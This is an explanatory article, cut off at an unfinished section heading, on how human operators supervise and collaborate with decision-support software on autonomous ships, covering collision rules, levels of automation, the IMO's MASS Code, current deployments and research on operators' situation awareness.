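# Decision support for human operators of autonomous ships

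## What human operators do when a ship navigates itself

An autonomous ship is one that can, to some degree, operate without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for international shipping, calls such a ship a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS). The term covers both a ferry whose captain watches while software steers and a survey vessel with nobody aboard.

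In both cases people are still responsible for the voyage. Some work on the ship, and others monitor or control it from a remote operations centre elsewhere (called a shore control centre in older papers). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) quotes an IMO definition that allows the centre to be at a fixed site ashore, at a mobile one, or on another crewed vessel. The person at the desk is the operator. In a collaborative decision, such as how to respond to traffic, the software may propose a new course and the operator may judge it, with one of the two having the authority to make the final decision. A decision support system is software that interprets the situation, warns of risk or proposes actions to the person who decides.

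Shipping companies want autonomous ships partly because they cannot find enough seafarers. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, cites a 2021 industry estimate that there would be a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026. The other usual argument is that automation would reduce human error, which causes 89 to 96 percent of collisions according to a review by Zhang and colleagues. However, that figure comes from accidents on ships run by people and leaves out the accidents those people prevented, so it cannot be used to predict how many collisions an automated ship would avoid.

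### Avoiding a collision from a conventional bridge

On an ordinary ship, one officer at a time is in charge of the bridge, often with a second person as lookout. International rules require the officer to watch and listen, whatever instruments the ship carries.

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the range and direction of anything that reflects them. Tracking an echo for a few minutes also gives another ship's course and speed. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which each ship transmits its identity, position, course and speed. AIS signals can reach around a headland that blocks radar, but AIS depends on working equipment aboard the other ship, and many small boats have none. An electronic chart shows the ship's own position on an official map of the seabed and coast, so the officer knows where the water is deep enough to turn.

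These instruments give the officer two quantities for every nearby ship. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach it. When the CPA is small, the officer monitors the other ship if the TCPA is an hour and acts if it is only a few minutes. A much older check needs only a compass and a window. If an approaching ship stays on the same bearing as it gets nearer, the two will probably collide.

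How an officer should respond to a risk of collision depends on the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In most encounters between ships in sight of one another, the rules make one the give-way ship and the other the stand-on ship. When two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. Its officer must act early and change course or speed enough for the other crew to notice. The officer of the stand-on ship must at first hold course and speed, so that the other crew can predict where it will be. The stand-on officer may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. Two powered ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. In fog, when the crews cannot see each other, neither ship is the stand-on ship.

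A powered ship keeps clear of one that is fishing or has lost the ability to manoeuvre. Crews signal these conditions with lights at night and black shapes hoisted by day. They also sound one short blast when turning to starboard, and five or more when they are unsure what the other ship is doing.

Much of the work is guessing what another crew intends, sometimes from as little as a slight change in the angle of a masthead light. The officer then alters course or speed and keeps watching until the other ship is past and clear.

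### Which of these tasks software takes over

Engineers usually divide an autonomous ship's software into navigation, guidance and control, as do Zhang and colleagues. In navigation, sensor fusion combines readings from radar, AIS, cameras and satellite positioning into one estimate of each object's position and motion. Guidance uses these estimates to plan a route that avoids other ships and shallows. Control moves the rudder and adjusts the engine to follow that route.

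An operator can intervene at any stage of the ship's navigation. They can correct the system's picture of its surroundings, for instance by recognising that a slow echo is a fishing boat with nets out. They can also approve, change or reject the planned route, or bypass the planner and steer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator handles the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and intervenes only when needed. They describe two supervisory jobs. In one, the operator evaluates incoming information and takes control unasked on detecting a problem, which is called a takeover. In the other, the operator stands by until the automation detects a problem and prompts them to act, which is called a handover.

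Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) has published an unusually concrete division of labour for four trial ships. Before certifying the ships, the ministry compared them task by task in a one-page table, *実証運航船４隻の比較* ("Comparison of the four demonstration ships").

| Task | Who does it on the four Japanese ships |
|---|---|
| Detecting other ships by radar and AIS | Software on all four |
| Watching by camera | Software on three, people on the passenger ferry |
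| Recognising lights, shapes and flashing signals | People on all four |
| Recognising sound signals and radio calls | People on all four |
| Planning a route that avoids collision and grounding | Software on all four |
| Carrying out the planned route | Software on all four, with human supervision specified for one |

The software handles the parts of navigation that depend on position and speed. People still handle the signals that crews use to tell each other what their ship is and what it is about to do. Under the COLREGs, those signals can determine which ship gives way, so a planner that works only from radar positions could calculate the closest point of approach (CPA) correctly and still apply the wrong rule. One of the ships, the *Mikage*, also has a 360-degree camera that feeds an augmented-reality display for the crew but is not connected to the planner.

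### The IMO's four degrees of autonomy

The IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees so that it could check which of its existing rules would still fit them. The definitions are in a 2021 circular, MSC.1/Circ.1638:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are aboard, ready to take control.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard.
3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard.
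4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

A ship can move between degrees during a single voyage. The scale describes where people are more clearly than what they do. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is aboard, and neither indicates whether the operator ashore is steering or watching software steer. Zhang and colleagues note that even at degree four, people monitor the ship and support its control, usually from shore. The IMO has since adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code.

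### Ships in service in 2025 and 2026

The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* carries up to 500 people between the Japanese port of Shin-Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. It passed two government inspections, in July and December 2025. The shipping company NYK (2026) explains that the first covers the design and leaves people involved in every task of the navigation system, and that after the second, the crew may sail the ship without the system's developers aboard. In a demonstration on 10 December, the captain watched the route and the surrounding ships on a monitor and touched no controls, even during docking, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). A report carried by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, mentions that the ferry's operator plans to make full use of the automation only when the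 crew know the system better.

Three cargo ships passed the same inspections as the ferry between January and March 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes all four ships as "Level 4". The foundation, which funds the programme, took that level from the scale for self-driving cars, and it does not correspond to the IMO's degree four. The ministry's announcement of the ferry's approval, MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), states that for now seafarers are always aboard, handling the radio and watching for lights and shapes. This arrangement is much closer to degree one on the IMO scale.

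Two onshore centres support these crews, one fixed at Nishinomiya and one on a trailer. The mobile centre has one booth for a navigator, who monitors the route, and another for an engineer, who monitors the engines (diagram in The Nippon Foundation's *World's First "Mobile Fleet Operation Center" Completed to Provide Remote Navigational Support*, 2025). *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the Nishinomiya centre supported two ships at once, the ferry and the container ship *Genbu*.

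Norway has gone further in moving crew jobs ashore, one at a time. At Horten, on the Oslofjord, Massterly runs a remote operations centre for three electric cargo vessels: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*, that carry groceries across the fjord. The chief engineer's job moved first. Kongsberg, the supplier, says the engineer can monitor and control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk. Massterly got approval to do this for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October, and began a three-ship trial in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

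The ratio of one person to three ships applies to machinery, and the bridge crews are still aboard. Krogness reports that in mid-2026 *Marit* still sailed with two people who could take control if necessary, and that the partners were seeking approval to move the navigator ashore next, then the captain.

The vessel with the strongest claim to be uncrewed is *Reach Remote 1*, which is 24 metres long and surveys and inspects seabed equipment for energy companies. From April 2025 it worked with a support vessel alongside so that people could watch it directly. In October the Norwegian Maritime Authority permitted it to operate without one, and it left for a gas field on its own, its owner announced (Reach Subsea, *Reach Remote 1*, 2025). This fits the IMO's degree three. The announcement doesn't give the number of people ashore. According to Kongsberg, a sister vessel has worked off Australia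 since December 2025, including one 26-day remote operation.

Some operators already watch several uncrewed craft at once. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which a small team ashore oversees multiple vessels. Haagensen, an executive at Ocean Infinity, which does the work, does not give the size of the team or the number of vessels. None of these deployments yet has one navigator ashore in charge of several cargo ships with empty bridges, although much of the promised saving in crew depends on that arrangement.

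### Judging the system through its own sensors

An operator ashore who distrusts the radar cannot look out of the window to check it, as an officer on the bridge can. Haagensen writes that decisions ashore have to come "from integrated data rather than direct observation". That data comes largely from the system whose proposals the operator is supposed to judge.

Suppose a small wooden boat without AIS lies ahead in a rough sea, and its radar echo gets lost among the echoes from the waves. The planner holds its course because the fused sensor picture contains no obstacle. The operator's display draws on the same picture, so it shows open water and a sensible route across it. An operator who checks the proposed route against the display will approve it, because that check cannot reveal the missing boat.

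Live video helps because a person may spot a boat that the software missed, but only if someone is watching that ship's video at the time. The displays now in development for fleets make this less likely. In the European project that Krogness describes, the crew ashore normally see only the most critical information from each ship so that they can watch several at once. The full view appears when a ship runs into difficulty and the system alerts them. This is reasonable as long as the software detects the problem, but it can't alert the crew to a boat it hasn't detected. The connection can also fail. Kongsberg reports that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas of *Reach Remote 1* occasionally disrupted it.

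Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, and Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* quotes some of them. One respondent wrote that today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to run without supervision. Another wrote that crews grow less alert because they expect an alarm for everything. These are opinions from people whose jobs are at stake, and they do not measure how often sensors fail or crews lose alertness. Together, though, they describe the operator's position fairly well. People must supervise because the sensors are unreliable, but from shore they must do so through those same sensors, with less practice at looking for themselves.

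To judge a proposed manoeuvre, the operator must have a clear picture of the traffic and know how reliable it is: how old each position is, whether more than one sensor supports it, and which parts of the surrounding sea no sensor covers well.

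## Who decides: models of the human–machine team

An operator with a clear picture of the traffic also needs to know which decisions are theirs and what the ship will do if they don't respond. Engineers have proposed several ways to specify this, and an international code has covered part of it since May 2026.

As an example of a collaborative decision, suppose an autonomous cargo ship must give way to a ferry crossing from starboard. The software proposes turning to starboard to pass behind the ferry. The operator sees that the turn leads towards some fishing boats and asks to slow down instead, which the ship does if the operator has the authority.

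Under remote control, the software would contribute nothing to the choice of manoeuvre, and under supervision, the operator may go hours without having to make one. Advice is harder to separate from collaboration. A radar that displays the closest point of approach (CPA) of every nearby ship is giving a form of advice, which has no effect if the officer never looks at it. But once software proposes a manoeuvre that it is ready to carry out, someone must have decided in advance what happens if the operator does not respond.

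### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale with ten levels. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the starting point for later maritime scales, including the IMO's four degrees. In its usual modern wording, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
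2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

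For a ship in traffic, the step from level five to level six matters most. At both levels the operator can stop a bad manoeuvre. If the operator does not respond, perhaps because another ship needs attention or the satellite link has dropped, the ship holds its course at level five but turns at level six.

At level five, the system does not manoeuvre without a person's consent, so the ship holds its course if the operator does not respond. This is dangerous on a give-way ship, which the COLREGs require to act early. Holding course is correct on a stand-on ship, which must at first keep its course and speed, and a level-six planner that turned such a ship too soon could confuse the other crew. A single level for the whole voyage will therefore suit some encounters badly.

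The scale also leaves out how long the operator has to respond. Level six covers both a ten-second and a ten-minute veto window, though the operator's job is very different in each. Takeover experiments try to measure how much time people need.

### Four stages, each automated separately

A single number cannot describe a system that is nearly autonomous in one respect and manual in another. In 2000 Sheridan, with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In collision avoidance, radar and AIS acquire the information, calculating CPA and TCPA is part of the analysis, the planner chooses a manoeuvre and the autopilot carries it out.

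The four Japanese demonstration ships have different levels of automation at different stages of this model, because people still do part of the first stage. A crew member who recognises a trawler by its lights must get that fact into the planner or overrule its plan. A single level for the whole ship would hide this problem, because planning can be highly automated even when the planner lacks information that the lookout has.

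Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested that designers choose a suitable level of automation for each stage instead of automating every stage as far as possible. Designers would first consider how a given level affects people's workload, situation awareness, readiness to notice a failure and skills, and then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The three researchers were therefore more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than choices in which a mistake could be disastrous.

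That advice works less well ashore than on a bridge. It leaves the decision to a person, but approval from shore offers little protection when a sensible choice relies on a faulty picture of the ship's surroundings, as with the undetected wooden boat. This is one reason designers of transparent displays have based their layers of information on the same four stages.

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, now uses these stages to define a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". A process is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine such actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. Read literally, that would cover software that only analyses traffic. The preamble narrows this somewhat, because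 the technology must add to or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, and better automation alone does not turn a conventional ship into a MASS.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes several other frameworks that separate how much the machine does from where the person sits. DNV, which certifies ships against technical rules, assesses navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately, and gives each one label for its mode of operation and another for the place of control. The technical specification ISO/TS 23860 provides a shared vocabulary for autonomous ships, including terms for how the ship, the remote operations centre and support services relate to one another.

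The European Maritime Safety Agency's risk tool adds a distinction between active and passive supervision, which roughly matches the difference between takeover and handover. Analysts using the tool must also consider the operator's response time and workload before they credit the centre with preventing an accident. That seems right, since an operator who is formally in charge but busy elsewhere can do little to prevent one.

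### Five ways an encounter can go

Levels and stages describe a design, but what happens in a particular encounter depends on who notices the hazard and what the operator does about it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the sequence as a loop. The system raises an alarm, then has a fixed period to find a solution by itself. If it finds one, the operator judges whether the solution is reliable and accepts or overrides it. If it finds none, the operator has to devise a plan, then consults a group leader before carrying it out. The loop repeats until the problem is over. This gives five scenarios, each with its own opportunity for human error.

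| Who notices the hazard | What happens next | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The operator accepts its proposal and the software carries it out | Approving a bad plan, or reacting too late to odd behaviour |
| Software | The operator rejects its proposal and takes control | Wrong rudder angle or thrust, bad timing, poor communication, confusion over roles |
| Software | It has no proposal, so the operator devises a manoeuvre and takes control | The same errors of execution and teamwork |
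| Operator only | The operator takes control unasked | The same errors of execution and teamwork |
| Nobody | The hazard goes unanswered | Missing it because information was wrong, late or unreadable |

Mistakes are hardest to see when the operator is accepting a proposal, even though this looks like the easy case. Zhang and colleagues attribute these mistakes partly to confirmation bias. An operator who has a sensible-looking route on the screen tends to look for reasons why it is fine. In the crossing with the ferry, the operator might confirm that the new course passes safely behind the ferry and approve the turn without checking for the fishing boats further along the route.

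The table is less convincing about rejected proposals, because it lists only errors of execution, as though the rejection were always sound. An operator can also reject a good manoeuvre and choose a worse one. Zhang and colleagues allow for this elsewhere, when they divide responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Too much trust in automation leads operators to rely on it when they shouldn't, and too little leads them to reject it when it is right. Wrongful rejection belongs in the same group as wrongful approval, because both are errors of judgement made before the manoeuvre is carried out.

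When the software has no proposal, the operator is probably in the worst position. The software has failed to resolve a situation that is likely to be difficult, and its attempt to recover has used up part of the time to closest point of approach (TCPA). The operator then has to start from nothing in the time that remains. A designer could shorten the recovery period, or show the operator the developing problem while the software is still working on it. Either change would interrupt the operator more often for problems that the software would have solved.

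All five scenarios assume that the software needs the operator's approval before it acts. A planner at level six adds another case, in which the ship turns if the operator says nothing. If that manoeuvre goes wrong, investigators will want to know why the operator did not stop it, even though no one approved it.

Zhang and colleagues also cite an analysis that compared remote control with remote supervision by listing the situations in which a human command could be unsafe. In the decision-making phase, the list was about 51 percent longer for remote control. They take this as a sign that control is more mentally demanding, but it is weak evidence, because analysts derived the situations from a model of the task, and counting them doesn't measure how often operators err or how hard they are thinking. The count for supervision was also almost bound to be lower, because the supervisor in the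 analysis has only one command to give, the switch to remote control, and could give it needlessly, at the wrong moment or not at all.

Accidents are a better test, but remotely supervised ships haven't been operating long enough to have had many. Lynch and other human-factors researchers therefore studied the crash of a drone controlled from the ground. They used the perceptual cycle model, in which a person's expectations guide what they do and look at, and what they then see changes their expectations. They drew one cycle for what the operators did and another for what they should have done. By comparing the two, they identified situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface design as important.

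Three of those four are decisions that an organisation makes long before the emergency. This fits the table above, where confusion over roles appears in every scenario that ends with a person in control. But this is a single aircraft accident, and the account of what should have happened came from people who knew how the flight ended. The case can show how unclear roles contribute to a crash, but not how often they would at sea.

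### Whether the machine is a teammate

Some researchers call the arrangement human–autonomy teaming and describe the software as a teammate. The word is defensible because, unlike a radar set, the software in a collaborative decision produces its own assessment and can revise its plan when the operator objects.

The word also gives designers a useful standard. A good officer tells colleagues what they are about to do, admits when they are unsure and asks for help while there is still time to give it. A planner that met a specification for a tool might compute excellent courses without doing any of these things. The five scenarios suggest that this behaviour would help, particularly when the software is about to run out of solutions.

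Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory took the idea further in its Intelligent Ship project, which explored how several specialised software agents might work with one another and with the crew of a future warship. This changes the problem of authority, because the agents' aims can conflict. One agent might recommend reducing speed to protect an engine while another recommends maintaining it to clear a crossing ship. Somebody has to rank those aims, and a crew member who sees only the agreed recommendation may never learn that the agents disagreed. The operator therefore needs to know when the agents' recommendations conflict, as well as the confidence level of each one.

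The objection to calling the planner a "teammate" is that only people can be held responsible. An officer who causes a collision can lose their licence, give evidence to an inquiry or go to prison, and knows this beforehand. None of this applies to software. Members of a human team can share the blame for a bad decision, but when an operator and a planner make one, all the blame falls on people. The word may encourage the operator to defer to the planner as they would to a trusted colleague, even though the operator must still answer for the result.

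The IMO's code is about right in letting software share tasks with humans but not responsibility. It defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so one list of tasks can include both. Its stated objectives include effective collaboration between them. But it requires a human master to be responsible for the ship, and it holds organisations accountable for the software they develop, deploy or operate.

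Naming the person who will answer for an accident does not make that person able to prevent one. Zhang and colleagues point out that accountability becomes difficult when people cannot understand the decisions for which they remain responsible. An operator who gets a few seconds to approve an unexplained turn is formally responsible but has very little control. Who is named matters less than whether that person has the time, information and means to refuse, and the code is fairly demanding about these.

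### What the MASS Code requires

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" throughout. Papers written before May 2026, including the review by Zhang and colleagues, describe drafts whose wording may differ from the adopted text. The numbering also changed, with the chapter on manning moving from Chapter 15 in a late draft to Chapter 14 in the adopted text.

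The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. In practice, these are large ships on international voyages. The committee also invited governments to apply the Code to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. Few of the autonomous ships now in service would come under the Code automatically. The Japanese ferry carries passengers, the Norwegian cargo vessels work within Norway, and the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* is almost certainly too small.

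The adopted code works function by function and does not use the four degrees, although MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes its scope in categories that closely match them: automation with a crew aboard, remote control with or without a crew, and full autonomy. Under the code, each function has a mode of operation, either autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people aboard, and the mode can change during a voyage. A ship could thus have autonomous route-keeping and remotely operated engines at the same time. For each mode, the owner should record which agent performs the function, which agent supervises it, and where each is. This is an improvement on the degrees, which mainly record where people are.

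#### Override and time to take control

The ship's operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions when appropriate, and intervene or override it. The override for autonomous navigation should be simple to use, give operators control immediately, and be independent of the navigation system, because a fault in that system could otherwise disable the override too.

An operator who has immediate control of a ship may not be ready to use it. The Code therefore provides that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness before they assume responsibility. It does not specify how much time is ample, so this must be justified in the approval of each ship. Another clause provides that crew and operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No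 human team could guarantee that, so the clause is better read as an instruction to designers not to rely on the operator as a backup in situations where the operator would take over too late.

Only one place should have control at any moment, and displays both ashore and aboard should show which one. This is meant to prevent a simple form of role confusion, in which two people each think the other is steering, or both try to steer.

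#### Voyage plans and collision avoidance

Navigation software should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it. If the software writes the plan, it should present it in a form the master can verify. This limits voyage planning to about level five on Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale.

Collision avoidance has no equivalent clause. The software should act in good time, follow the COLREGs, base its action on an assessment of the risk and avoid creating a new danger. It should stay within set limits of the planned route and alert the master if circumstances require it to depart from the plan. So if the ship's approved design allows it, the software may be free to turn for the ferry and return to its route without a human's consent, and this would put it at level six or seven.

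The split is sensible because there is plenty of time to approve a voyage plan, whereas requiring consent for each avoiding turn would recreate the problem of the give-way ship whose operator doesn't respond. If avoiding the ferry takes the ship well outside its permitted track, the master should get an alert, but the text doesn't make clear whether the larger turn counts as a modification that must wait for approval. An owner would need to settle this beforehand in the ship's own documents.

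#### The master

Under the Code, every ship should have one human master responsible for it at any given time, whatever its mode of operation, though the master may change during a voyage. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. This agrees with the plan for the Norwegian vessel *Marit*, where the partners want to move the navigator ashore before the captain. The Code would not allow the captain to move ashore until nobody else remained on board.

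The text does not forbid one person from being master of several ships. This could cause problems, because it specifically names the master as the person who approves voyage plans. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. National authorities and company procedures therefore determine whether a watch officer ashore may approve a change of plan while the master of several ships is asleep.

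#### Fallback states

The Code distinguishes the limits of a single function from those of the whole ship. A function has an operational design domain, the conditions under which it works as intended. The ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do safely as an integrated system. If fog blocks the cameras' view, the camera system has left its design domain. The ship may still be within its envelope if it can navigate safely by radar at a lower speed, which the Code calls a degraded state.

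When the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and tested in advance, and notify the crew and operators. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular state. The ship might stop, hold position or anchor, and under the Code, anchors should work by remote or automatic command during a fallback. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. If these fail, contingency plans apply.

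A fallback state can endanger other ships. If a stand-on ship loses its link and stops dead in front of a ferry, the ferry's officer will have had no reason to expect it. The Code provides that the fallback response should avoid harm to other ships, which implies that designers need different responses for open water and close traffic. The fallback state also determines what the ship does when a broken connection prevents the operator from responding. Designers need to plan for this at level five, where the ship waits for an approval that may never come.

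### From voluntary code to binding rules

The Code's main gap is human–automation interaction, the subject of this section. According to IMO's report of the session, Saudi Arabia proposed including it in the text, but the committee deferred it to an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report on how the voluntary Code works in practice. The Cook Islands objected more broadly that the draft gave too little attention to the human element. One delegation thought there was too little experience of remote operations centres to decide whether to treat them as part of a ship's bridge, but the adopted text lets national authorities treat them that way.

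Work on a mandatory IMO code for autonomous ships should begin in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. A new chapter XVI of SOLAS would make the code binding. The date of entry into force could still change, because the road map annexed to IMO's report includes a check on whether the code is mature enough and a possible revision of that date. Some delegations had argued that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

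The committee has not yet decided how the experience-building phase will work. It is due to consider the framework at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). What governments agree to collect will matter, because collisions are rare and records of them alone would reveal little about operators. Records of each proposal, the operator's answer and the time it took would show how often operators reject the software's advice and whether they were right to.

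## Situation awareness away from the ship

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams that run ships from shore, covers several studies that treat this as the standard model. An operator who lacks situation awareness can still approve a good turn without having noticed the ship that made it necessary, so a record of the operator's answer does not show what the operator knew when giving it.

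### Awareness of the traffic and of the automation

In the earlier example, a ferry crosses the autonomous cargo ship's path from starboard. At level one, perception, the operator sees the ferry on the display and notes its bearing and speed. At level two, comprehension, they realise that the bearing is not changing, so the ships may collide, and that their own ship has to give way. At level three, projection, they work out that a turn to starboard will take their ship safely behind the ferry and then towards the fishing boats.

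A failure at one level usually leads to errors at the levels above it. But an operator can perceive everything and still misjudge the situation, for instance by taking the ferry's steady bearing as a sign that nothing is happening.

On a conventional bridge, most of this effort goes into following the traffic. An operator ashore must also know which mode the ship is in, which objects the planner has taken into account and what the automation will do next. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, illustrates the danger of not knowing these things with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft when they could not make sense of what their screens showed. MacKinnon, Man and colleagues (2015), in *Command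 and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, feared that a stressed operator ashore might likewise be unable to diagnose a sudden failure of an opaque system in time to recover.

Engineers also apply the term "situational awareness" to software. Zhang and colleagues describe this as using fused sensor data to determine where the ship is and what is happening around it. The resulting data model may be very good while the operator's awareness is poor, or the reverse.

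Zhang and colleagues report that a mismatch between the operator's awareness and the system's increases stress and impairs decisions. This is a reason to show operators how the system understands the situation, but not to aim for perfect agreement, because the two may agree only because both have missed the same thing, like the undetected wooden boat.

### What officers lose when they leave the ship

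Seafarers use "ship sense" for what they pick up from being aboard. Man, Lundh and Porathe (2021), in *Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling*, asked ten student officers at Chalmers University of Technology what they did to handle a ship and what would change if they did it from an office. The students mentioned radar and AIS, but talked most about what they felt, such as the roll and pitch, their sense of balance, and how sluggishly a loaded ship responds to the helm. One said that a ship starts to vibrate and pitch when it changes course even slightly. They also thought that the body reacted faster than the instruments.

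Officers on board use what they feel to handle the ship. In a narrow channel, the flow of water between hull and bank can pull a ship sideways, and an officer who feels this slows down or corrects the turn. In heavy weather, the slam of the bow into waves shows that the ship is going too fast. An operator ashore can get some of the same information from a gyroscope or an accelerometer, but has to think to check the reading and then work out what it means. Losing these sensations therefore weakens perception, the first level of situation awareness, and in turn comprehension, the second.

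The students also expected to feel less fear ashore. One said that people there would be less stressed, and perhaps too relaxed. When asked for priorities, the group put situation awareness first, followed by information overload and organisation. None of the ten had served as an officer, and Man and colleagues suspected that some saw crewless ships as a threat to their careers, which may have influenced their answers. These answers are reasonable evidence of what ship sense consists of, but weak evidence of how much its loss matters.

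How much situation awareness a remote operator lacks depends partly on what data the ship sends ashore. *Regulatory Requirements on the Competence of Remote Operator* proposes a way to assess this for a given control centre. Analysts list the bridge instruments and the kinds of ship sense that an officer needs for awareness, then rate what an operator with only limited data would lack.

Experience may fill part of the gap. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Kato (2026) had 16 certificated deck officers work in pairs to avoid collisions in a simulated remote operations centre, then asked them which skills the work required. They rated every skill on the list as necessary, and many added time at sea as a further requirement. Officers with at least five years at sea tended to judge a situation by combining reports from colleagues with their knowledge of how the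 ship handles, as one would expect if level two and three awareness relied on memory instead of sensation. However, these findings come from a questionnaire, and most of the officers who recommended long sea service had a great deal of it themselves.

If Kato is right, the supply of such people is a problem. Porathe asks how long experienced officers would keep their skills at a desk, and where the next generation would learn. When steam replaced sail, cadets still needed time on sailing ships to qualify, and one Finnish owner kept a sailing fleet running partly on apprentices' fees.

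### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to ask operators how aware they felt, but people who missed the ferry do not know that they missed it. Endsley's alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests what they actually know. In a ship simulator, it would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers break the task down to find out what the operator needs to know, and write questions for each of the three levels.
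2. The operator begins a simulated watch.
3. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the researchers halt the simulation and blank the screens.
4. The operator answers from memory. Where is the ferry? Which ship must give way? If the ship follows the proposed route, what will it pass closest to?
5. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record and score each level.
6. They resume the run and halt it again later.

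*Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT* reports a study in which 26 experienced mariners avoided collisions and monitored a route in a full bridge simulator, sometimes with a traditional layout of separate instruments and sometimes with an integrated navigation system. In poor visibility, their situation awareness was significantly higher with the integrated system. This finding probably carries over in part to remote operations centres, because a conventional bridge is most like one in poor visibility, when officers depend on their instruments.

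The validity of a SAGAT score depends on the questions asked. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, which concerns cars, warns that researchers who wrote earlier driving tests may have built in their own assumptions about what a driver should be aware of. A test designed for a ship's bridge would have the same defect if used ashore, since it would have no questions about the satellite link. For remote drivers, *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* suggests adding questions on transmission quality and whether all the vehicle's systems are working. Tests for ships should cover at least the age of the radar picture and the current mode.

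Asking operators how sure they are of each answer would also help. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu, in *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation*, reproduce a grid by Endsley and a colleague that combines awareness with confidence. The worst case is poor awareness with high confidence. An operator with poor awareness and low confidence tends to delay. On a ship, that can mean slowing down to gain time, which is often a sound response.

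Researchers cannot freeze a real ship in traffic, so they use SAGAT in simulators. Some have also relaxed its procedure. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues stopped a simulated voyage at two fixed points, each when the forward camera view failed, and interviewed the operators about their thoughts instead of scoring answers. They also tracked where the operators looked. Two of the three looked at the forward view 72 to 92 percent of the time, while the third divided the time fairly evenly between that view, the chart and the ship's data. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more, one of them increasing from 34 to 52 percent of the time.

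The test had three participants, all from the institute that ran it, so those percentages are weak evidence about operators in general. The method also shows what the operators looked at, but not whether they understood the situation correctly. It did reveal a fault in the simulator, which had no view astern, so the operators had trouble keeping track of ships behind them.

### What went wrong in the MUNIN trials

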